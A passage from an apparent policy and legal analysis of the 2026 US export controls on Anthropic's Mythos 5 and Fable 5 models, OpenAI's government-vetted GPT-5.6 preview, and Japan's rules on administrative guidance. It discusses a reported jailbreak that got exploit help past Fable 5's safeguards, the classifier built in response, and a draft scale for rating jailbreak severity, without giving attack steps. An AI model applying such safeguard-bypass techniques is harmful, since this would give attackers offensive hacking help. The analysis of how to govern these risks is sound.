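Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, the part of the 2018 Act that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The law sets out a slow process for deciding which technologies to put under export controls. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president leads a regular review with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. They must consider what foreign countries are developing, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would work. The process must "include a notice and comment period", according to the copy on the legal website Justia. Commerce then controls the technologies "identified pursuant to" that process,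 and it can use interim controls, such as telling a person that a licence is required.

Critics can argue that Commerce may impose an interim control only on a technology that has already gone through the review. On the government's reading, interim controls exist because the review is slow, and Congress gave informing one person as an example. The wording favors the critics, since even interim controls apply to technology "identified" by the review. The government could point out that Commerce requested public comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, although AI is a much broader category than two named models.

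Lutnick needed a broad control quickly, but each provision seems to offer only breadth or speed. Section 744.22(b) clearly allows a private letter without consultation, but it is about military intelligence in particular countries. Section 4817 could support a wider control, but it seems to require a process that nobody has shown took place. Commerce could have looked instead to the Treasury's sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services for Russia, but that route is even weaker legally, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay. Sanctions law protects "informational materials" and has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

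Anthropic did not take these arguments to court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it went beyond the statute. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before the court ruled on that question. Even a strong argument might have failed, because courts review decisions made under the Act narrowly.

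### The case for acting early

A good defence of the letter has to rest on the danger as well as the wording of the law. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. An official who heard that someone had got past those safeguards could reasonably worry about what the next person would get out of the model, even if Amazon's results were modest. The government could restore access if the worry proved unfounded, as it did after 18 days, but if it left access open and the worry proved right, it could not undo what foreign agencies had already done or learned.

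Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, makes a version of this case, but his main point is that the government should choose openly between two theories. The first depends on whether a model gives an adversary something not available elsewhere, and the second only on whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second theory, because waiting for proof that an ability is new may mean acting too late. It is also easier to administer, since officials do not have to know what every other model can do. But almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous.

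The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if hacking ability justified the controls, the government should have applied them to many more companies' models. Officials said the other models were less capable than Mythos. But that answer is about the underlying model, which Anthropic had already released to selected partners in April without export controls. The government's case would have been much stronger if it had published an explanation of what had changed. Just Security suggested that Commerce issue public guidance on the threat, what would fix it, and whether other models might pose the same threat.

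### What Kessler told Congress

On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export bureau, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about his budget. His prepared statement did not mention Anthropic, but members asked about the letter. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. Kessler would not confirm or deny the reports, according to S&P Global (2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that officials had evaluated for themselves what could go wrong if the model spread.

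This does not necessarily contradict the press accounts. A phone call could have led officials to make an evaluation that then led to the order. But only about a day passed between Jassy's warning and the letter, so any new evaluation must have been quick or relied on earlier work.

When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was a job for CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the safeguards in place before June 12 and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the office Kessler named thought well of safeguards that his department had treated as inadequate. Officials could still have considered the model too dangerous even with strong safeguards, but the order would then have rested on a judgement that CAISI's tests alone could not support. The public knows CAISI's opinion only from Anthropic,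 and CAISI has not published the tests.

Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review took place. He said none was required because the other departments review licence applications, not letters telling a company to apply. He is right about the usual practice for is-informed letters, but this does not answer the objection about section 4817, which has its own interagency process for deciding what counts as an emerging technology.

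The June order described the path it set out for companies as voluntary. When Representative Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path.

Until then, a company that feared penalties for staying out of the review had to infer them from what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler made the connection in public, which nearly meets the requirement in Nozick's definition that the official communicate a consequence. His remark could still be a warning rather than a threat. He was only describing the law if the bureau would restrict a dangerous model whether or not its developer had joined the review, but he was making a threat if it would restrict a model because the developer had stayed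 out. S&P Global paraphrases the part of his answer that mentions the order, so his exact words may have been less pointed, but companies have to decide what to do based on what they think he meant.

Either way, the remark encourages developers to join the review only if joining protects them, since a company has little reason to go through a burdensome review if its model may be barred anyway. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before its launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Other developers may conclude that cooperation offers limited protection. To change their minds, the government would need to treat cooperative companies predictably.

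Kessler's prepared statement (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, describes a more orderly kind of pressure. "Following discussions" with his bureau, several carmakers had decided to remove foreign adversaries' technology from their American cars. Those companies were under pressure too, but they could read a published rule that bans such software starting in model year 2027 and hardware starting in 2030. They knew what the bureau could demand, while AI companies had only a private letter to one competitor.

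Kessler seemed to accept that this would change. When asked whether the administration would create public rules for evaluating frontier models, he replied, "I think that's going to happen," according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. But he also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He was speaking to Representative Keith Self, a Republican who doubted that Congress should pay for more enforcement. The framework the White House completed three weeks later was not public.

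### Questions from both parties

Members of Congress had reacted cautiously to the order from the start, as CyberScoop (2026) reported in the week after the letter. On June 18, two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order without saying it was wrong. Their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked on what basis Commerce had skipped the process in section 4817, what facts supported the finding about military intelligence, and which agencies or outside testers had contributed to that finding.

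Several questions were about events that Anthropic and the officials described differently. The members asked when the government had first raised its concerns and through what channel, whether it had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and whether the company had seen the evidence and had a chance to respond. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested all of them against one standard. A dated log of calls and a table of test results would have answered most of these questions.

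They asked for a reply by June 26, the same day Commerce partly relented. Kessler's testimony in July answered the question about interagency review but few of the others. In his opening statement at that hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. The five Democratic senators who wrote in August were still asking for the standards, and they also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable capability (U.S. Senate).

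### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials almost immediately, first online and then at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials instead, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The article's sources said officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed the security concerns, but it was unclear what that would take.

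On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex to the letter listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Earlier that month, about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing. Lutnick exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed institutions, so the government no longer barred people from the model for their nationality alone.

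He did not mention Fable 5. For the next four days, on the wording of the two letters, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, which has more safeguards. The difference makes sense if officials were thinking about customers, since Commerce could approve a list of institutions for Mythos 5 but could not do that for the general public, though it makes less sense for Anthropic's own staff.

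Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" seems inconsistent with the June order, which disclaimed licensing. The R Street Institute had already described the June 12 directive as the mandatory preclearance that the order disclaimed, and said it involved even less process than the voluntary review.

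Anthropic's main technical concession was the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company also tested whether other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. This comparison was important because Moussouris had listed only Anthropic models in Amazon's research. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check it.

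The comparison also makes the new classifier look less useful. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. The block may therefore do little to hinder an attacker, though it causes users some inconvenience. The classifier may still have been worth building to show officials that Anthropic could respond quickly to a report, or because the same prompt might have led Fable 5 to produce more dangerous work on harder software.

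Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, designated agencies get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide its reports on threats before publishing them.
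- It will set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick wrote in his letter of June 30 that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that he gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. "Should circumstances change" is also so broad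 that the models might not stay available even if Anthropic kept every promise.

### The jailbreak severity scale

The company and the government had spent much of June arguing about how serious one jailbreak was, without a shared way to measure it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the scale it was developing with Amazon and other companies. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

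- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula underestimates the danger, for instance when no fix will be available soon, but they cannot lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing finding, although the developer could still influence the initial scores.

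Capability gain matters most because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, since the example assumes that no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that let a model do the same today would score zero.

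Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero for capability gain by Anthropic's tests, since much weaker models gave the same results. Sacks would presumably reject that score, but if both sides had agreed on a scale beforehand, they would have known which experiment to run. An engineer could have given Amazon's prompts to several other models in an afternoon. If the score had been low, officials might have left the model online and asked for a new classifier within a week or two. Anthropic would have had a much harder time arguing that nothing needed fixing if the score had been high.

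But Anthropic had made essentially this comparison on June 12. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other public models had the ability shown in the report, and Amodei had made the same argument by telephone before the letter arrived. The comparison did not persuade the officials. A score would have helped only if they trusted whoever calculated it, so CAISI or another outside tester would have been a better scorer than Anthropic.

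The scale is also based on Hoefer's first theory, that an ability matters only if attackers cannot get it elsewhere. An official who thinks a model with Mythos's abilities is dangerous, regardless of what one jailbreak has shown so far, would reject the scale rather than dispute the score. The scale also does not address the other reported worries, such as Chinese access to Mythos or the time needed to harden government systems, and it sets no consequences for any level. Anthropic promises to start work at once on the most severe jailbreaks, but no agency has agreed to refrain from acting when a score is low.

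### Promises made to lift an order

Some of Anthropic's commitments look more voluntary than others. The company had given US officials early access to models since 2024, and Amodei had written earlier in June that the government should be able to block models that outside testing found unacceptably risky, so it would probably have continued early testing without an order. It might also have shared more about misuse, since it already published misuse reports. But it seems unlikely to have built the new classifier so urgently if its models had been online. Amodei had argued on June 12 that the bypass was narrow, Anthropic still maintains that the bypass allowed only routine defensive work, and the classifier makes Fable 5 more annoying for programmers.

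A company can also make a promise reluctantly without being coerced. Companies often settle with regulators, and courts usually hold them to the terms, partly because they could have fought the case instead. Anthropic's alternatives were poor. It could have applied for licences, but doing so for hundreds of millions of individual users was impractical. It could have sued, but it might have waited months for a ruling while its best models earned nothing. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that open hostility with the administration could have threatened that plan. These facts meet the part of Wertheimer's test that requires the target to have had no reasonable choice. The other part, whether the order left Anthropic worse off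 than it ought to have been, depends on the unsettled legal questions about the letter.

Anthropic, which had its own reasons to describe the outcome favorably, called the resolution "constructive" and said it hoped the collaboration would lead to rules for every frontier developer. That hope is consistent with what Amodei had wanted before the letter, but a company that had just accepted burdens its competitors did not share would also want such rules.

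Lutnick described the outcome in terms of obedience. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that when asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, he said, "We trust Anthropic," and added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." That same month, news emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had examined them. Anthropic had already promised to work with the government on protocols for future models, and Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if he decided that it had broken its word. Because the detailed terms were private, outsiders could not tell whether refusing the request would have breached them.

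## OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and government approval of customers

On Wednesday, June 24, 2026, while both of Anthropic's models were still offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. No published account mentions an order to OpenAI. OpenAI still postponed the public launch and let officials vet its first customers, so its case is harder to classify than Anthropic's.

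### From an open launch to 20 customers

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's models on June 12. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes weeks of talks. In the last week of June, OpenAI gave officials its plan for a staggered release. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to limit the model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

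Gizmodo reports that Lutnick called Altman to advise against even the staggered launch until other agencies had signed off. Axios' source put it more mildly, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

Altman told employees the same day that OpenAI would start with a limited preview because the government had asked for one, according to The Information. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". The preview began on Friday, June 26, with about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*).

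Officials cited the model's hacking ability as their reason. Axios' source called the model "Mythos-like", and OpenAI largely agreed. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. Sol also found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level of its risk scale.

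It is less clear who proposed the staged release. Altman posted on X that it was "bad news" that GPT-5.6 was starting in preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". But in its announcement, OpenAI also justified the staged release partly on safety grounds, saying that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI first planned an open launch, drew up the staged plan during its talks with officials, and came to see some merit in it.

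OpenAI also described the approvals differently in public. It said that it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). This sounds milder than "approving access customer by customer", but the two would be the same in practice if OpenAI waited for a favourable answer before giving each customer access.

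On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Altman told CNBC soon afterwards, "I thought it was a very productive process," and said OpenAI would learn how to make it better next time. In his June memo he had written that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". He could have been satisfied with this negotiation and still not want to repeat it for every product. But he expected to need the same officials' cooperation for his next release, which is a reason to discount his praise.

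The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. This may be true if officials approved individual customers during the preview and then did not object to the wider launch. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the account that Lutnick wanted every relevant agency's approval. The White House also had reasons to avoid the word "approval", which would have suggested the licensing that the June order disclaimed and might have made the government share the blame if someone misused the model. And if the government made no decision, a company or customer that objected would have nothing to appeal.

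### The request and the call under the *Vullo* factors

Several appeals courts use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion. The factors come from cases about speech, so a court would probably not apply them to a request prompted by a model's hacking ability, but they are still useful for sorting the evidence.

The White House offices' wording and tone seem appropriate, since by every account they asked. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* quotes a White House official as saying that the administration continued "to collaborate with frontier AI labs", but nobody has published the request itself. Lutnick's reported comments sound less neutral in both versions. A commerce secretary who says that agencies should sign off before a launch is describing something close to a permit, even if he presents it as advice. But his exact words are unknown, and "approved"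 may have been the source's word or Axios'.

The request and the call differ on the second factor, regulatory authority. Neither White House office can bar a model, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the June order relies on incentives to participate rather than on statutory enforcement powers. But Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier and could have signed another. Although that letter had a weak legal basis, OpenAI would have had to withdraw its model before disputing a similar one. The Supreme Court read Maria Vullo's mild guidance letters together with her private meeting with Lloyd's, and a judge could likewise read the request and the call together. AI companies could hardly separate the two themselves, since Gold reports that they were confused about which agency was in charge.

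The evidence on whether OpenAI perceived a threat is mixed. The company said it had agreed because a preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That implies an open launch on June 26 was a worse path, and one obvious reason is that the government might have stopped it. OpenAI could also have worried that an early attack using the model would turn the public against it. OpenAI has not said publicly that it feared a penalty, but that does not settle the matter. In *Backpage*, the credit card executives denied that the sheriff had coerced them, and the court still ruled against him. On the other hand, OpenAI told both the government and the public that this kind of process should not become the default, which a badly frightened company probably would not have done.

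The last factor, whether the official referred to adverse consequences, favors the government most, because no published account describes an official telling OpenAI what would happen if it refused. The Second Circuit called this factor perhaps the most important, although an official can also make a threat through context. Here, Commerce had just forced a competitor's models offline. But if a competitor's punishment always counted as an unspoken threat, every request that followed an enforcement action would be coercive. A more reasonable rule would count it only if the official alludes to the earlier case, or if the request is so close to that case in time and subject that the official must know it will sound like a threat. The call seems to meet the second condition, because Lutnick had acted against a similar model in the same month.

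The White House request by itself therefore looks like persuasion. The call is closer to coercion, mainly because of who made it. If the case had concerned speech, the request and the call together might have led a judge to let a lawsuit proceed, but a plaintiff would need better evidence to win.

### Cooperation or compliance

Several facts support the view that OpenAI was a willing partner. It had been talking to officials before the controls on Anthropic, and it had supported the June order, under which a developer and the government can choose early users together. It also had its own reasons to be cautious with a model this capable. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April without being told to, and OpenAI already ran a similar programme, called Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. The request was also short-lived, and Axios' source denied that it reflected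 a more heavy-handed approach, saying, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber."

Adam Conner makes the opposite case most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that OpenAI must have noticed what the government had done to Anthropic, and that the export controls implicitly threaten every future frontier model. In his view, a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies that do not comply with its requests. The think tank is progressive and strongly critical of President Trump, but people on his own side have said similar things. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, describing an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

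What OpenAI could foresee on June 24 also favours Conner's reading. When Altman agreed to delay the public launch, Anthropic's models had been offline for twelve days with no end date, and an open launch could have put OpenAI in the same position. A preview kept some customers, avoided any risk of criminal penalties and came with a rough timetable. Altman did not know then that the order would last not much longer than the voluntary delay. Anthropic's users went without Fable 5 for just under three weeks, and OpenAI's public launch slipped by about two.

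Each reading explains part of what happened. OpenAI's worries about misuse are enough to explain a preview, since developers had staged releases before. They explain less well why the government should approve the customers one by one, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both run restricted programmes with their own lists. OpenAI's support for the June order only partly explains this, because the order describes working with the government to select partners and does not give officials a veto.

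A few facts would go a long way towards deciding between the two:

- **When OpenAI gave up the open launch.** If it did so before June 12, the example of Anthropic cannot have been the reason. Even then, fear might have played some part, because Axios had reported in early May that AI companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps".
- **What Lutnick said about refusing.** A mention of export controls would make the call look like a threat, and an assurance that OpenAI was free to launch would make it look like advice.
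- **Whether the other agencies had signed off by Friday.** The preview began two days after the call. If OpenAI went ahead without the sign-offs that Lutnick reportedly wanted, it had more freedom than the compliance reading suggests.
- **Whether officials turned down any customers.** If they did and OpenAI served those customers anyway, the government was only giving feedback.
- **Whether Commerce had prepared a letter to OpenAI.** A draft would show that a penalty was a real possibility. It would not show whether Commerce meant to use it only to stop the launch.

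OpenAI and the government hold most of this information, and neither has much reason to publish it. OpenAI would not want to tell investors that it gives in to threats, and the government would not want to admit making them. Reports also differ on who tested the model. AlgeriaTech, a news site relaying another outlet's report, credited CAISI's staff with the review that led to the wider release, whereas Transformer described CAISI as only peripherally involved.

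### Anthropic's list of Mythos users

The government's interest in AI companies' customers began with Anthropic. When it launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 partners, all of them American technology or financial firms. According to Herrera and Nolan, it then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. The agencies' role at this stage was consultation, because they gave their views and Anthropic chose whom to invite.

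Within weeks the agencies' role had grown. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. These numbers roughly match the expansion Anthropic announced on June 2. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 organisations and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new ones. If both reports describe the same expansion, the government approved a little over two-thirds of the new users and learned of the rest afterwards.

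One of the additions was the telecommunications company, suspected of links to China, that Anthropic cut off after officials asked it to. Some news reports identified it as South Korea's SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for considering it linked with China. The case is a good argument for giving the government some role, because intelligence agencies may know things about a company's owners or contacts that Anthropic cannot find out. But a company that loses access because of secret suspicions cannot answer them, and other customers may hear about them.

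No published rule covered Anthropic's addition of the 50 organisations, but the Post reported that the growing list and the inclusion of the Korean company damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. Anthropic apparently saw the approval of its first list as part of a consultation, while at least some officials saw it as a limit. A written agreement on who had the final say might have prevented the misunderstanding.

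After the government imposed export controls, its list of approved institutions replaced Anthropic's. On June 26, Lutnick cleared more than 100 institutions for Mythos 5, all of them American, which left out Glasswing's overseas members. The controls ended four days later, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve those members. Yet it announced that day only that it had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations", following the government's approval. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the model restricted for safety reasons, or because Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

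### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. On July 17 CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reported that officials had begun deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. According to The Next Web's summary, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the report means that officials would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. CNBC also reported that a White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies take part voluntarily.

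There is weaker evidence that Gold Eagle itself makes these decisions than that someone in the government does. Quartz (2026) attributes the claim about Gold Eagle to a single person familiar with the matter. The White House's announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), describes a system for receiving reports of software flaws, checking them, ranking them and getting them fixed, but does not mention choosing who may use a model. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) adds that the clearinghouse does not change the order's separate process for frontier models, which covers trusted partners.

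CNBC's source could still be right about how things work in practice. Gold Eagle uses frontier models to look for flaws and tries to avoid having several organisations scan the same software. Whoever assigns that work has reason to care which organisations have the best models, and the same few officials may be involved in both programmes. A clearinghouse could thus come to control access without any document giving it that power.

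The framework that the White House completed in August was supposed to decide who the trusted partners would be. But after officials had briefed the companies, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which organisations would qualify and whether any foreign government could. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported widespread confusion outside the administration about how the programme works.

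### The current rules

In August, Anthropic opened a public route to its restricted models by letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code for flaws, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was then still expanding Glasswing "alongside US government partners", focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

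On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that security teams can now apply for one of three tiers of access, all of which include the company's most capable models, with safeguards that block less. Existing Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access. A parallel programme serves life sciences researchers. Organisations that pass this vetting can use Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

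Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes these as the company's own programmes and does not say that new applicants need government approval. Officials may have stopped reviewing names, or they may still do so privately. Applicants can therefore find out how to apply to Anthropic, but not whether they must also pass an unpublished test. The published accounts give no comparable rules for OpenAI's models beyond the customer-by-customer approvals of June and the reported control over Daybreak.

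### Security, favouritism and those left out

Restricting a model that is very good at hacking can give defenders time to fix their software before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic wrote in June, a week before releasing Fable 5, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos's hacking abilities. Giving fewer organisations access also lowers the risk that a spy or criminal gets in. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organisation independently has a 0.5 percent chance each year of letting one in. The chance that at least one organisation does so in a year is about 10 percent with 20 organisations and about 63 percent with 200.

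Every organisation left off the list also has to defend itself with weaker tools. OpenAI objected that the process kept its best models from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them", among others. The objection is sound, even though OpenAI also wanted to sell the model. A hospital or foreign bank that runs the same software as a listed company is exposed to the same flaws. It benefits if the listed company finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, but this doesn't help with flaws in its own systems.

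The restrictions also delay attackers less if they can get similar abilities elsewhere. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 around the time of the CNBC report, and the model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic in June, wrote of Kimi K3's success, "This is how you lose the AI race." One benchmark does not show that Kimi K3 is equally good at hacking, so the result does not refute the case for a delay, but it suggests that the delay should be short.

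The risk of favouritism comes mainly from how officials choose. In Conner's hypothetical examples, an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats, or holds back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. A more ordinary problem is that access is worth money. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's Bedrock service was one of the routes to the GPT-5.6 preview. Even a decision made purely for security reasons therefore affects which cloud companies and customers get ahead. Without published criteria, a company that is turned down cannot tell whether the decision was based on security or politics.

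Control over access also gives officials influence over customers. A bank that hopes to become a trusted partner, or fears losing that status, has a reason not to criticise the administration in public, even if nobody has asked it to keep quiet. In Nozick's terms, early access begins as an offer, because the bank did not have it before. Once the bank's competitors have it and its own security depends on it, the prospect of losing it is much more like a threat.

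Investors and executives disagreed about the government's involvement, but many disliked its unpredictability. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish" for AI companies. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription business, thought it "super important" for the government to be involved but wanted a better balance between safety and access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation and complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

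Some secrecy about the criteria is reasonable because publishing them would tell adversaries what the government checks, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) points out. A front company that knew the test for trusted partners could arrange its ownership to pass. But the government could publish the security controls a partner must have, the office that decides and its deadline. It could also give a rejected company at least an unclassified summary of the reasons, which is about what the court in *Ralls* required in another national security case.

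Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to grant that power for a limited time, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Most of these checks can follow the restriction, so they need not delay it. The law would do less about informal requests like the one to OpenAI unless the disclosure requirement also covered them, because an agency that gets what it wants by asking never has to use the power Congress has limited.

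## Legal limits on official advice in Japan, the European Union and the United States

Japanese ministries had long steered companies with suggestions instead of orders, a practice called administrative guidance, when the Administrative Procedure Act took effect in October 1994. Critics had complained that the practice was opaque. The Act allows it but sets out how officials may use it.

### Japan's rules on administrative guidance

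The government's English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), covers "guidance, recommendations, advice, or other acts" by which an agency asks particular people to do or not do something without issuing a binding decision. Recipients get several protections:

- Officials must rely on voluntary cooperation and may not treat anyone worse for refusing (Article 32).
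- An agency that cannot or does not intend to use a licensing power may not force compliance by hinting that it might (Article 34).
- Officials must say what they want, why, and who is responsible. If they mention that the agency could use a licensing or enforcement power, they must cite the provision, state its requirements and explain why the case meets them (Article 35).
- A company that receives guidance orally can ask for it in writing, and the agency must normally provide it (also Article 35).
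- Before giving the same guidance to several companies, an agency must write guidelines and normally publish them (Article 36).
- A company told to correct a violation can ask the agency to stop if it thinks the guidance does not meet the requirements of the law behind it. The agency must then look into the complaint (Article 36-2).

Some of these rules would have addressed complaints that American AI companies and their critics made in 2026. An official who mentioned export controls in a call with Anthropic would have had to explain why the legal conditions applied to Fable 5. The White House would normally have had to publish the framework it showed only to selected developers.

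The Act also has large gaps. It exempts guidance given expressly to collect information, so officials who only ask a cloud company what its researchers have found do not have to follow these rules. It also exempts all guidance from local governments. The chapter on guidance sets no penalty for officials who break it, so a company that has lost money usually has to sue for damages.

A company that refuses advice is still subject to the agency's existing powers. If a product breaks a safety law, the agency can ban it whether or not the maker turned down earlier advice. Under the Act, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter of June 12 if it had valid grounds, but Anthropic's refusal could not have been one of them. The Act thus applies Nozick's distinction between a warning and a threat, and it has the same weakness, because an official who wants to punish a refusal can usually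 find another reason to act.

### The Shinagawa building permit

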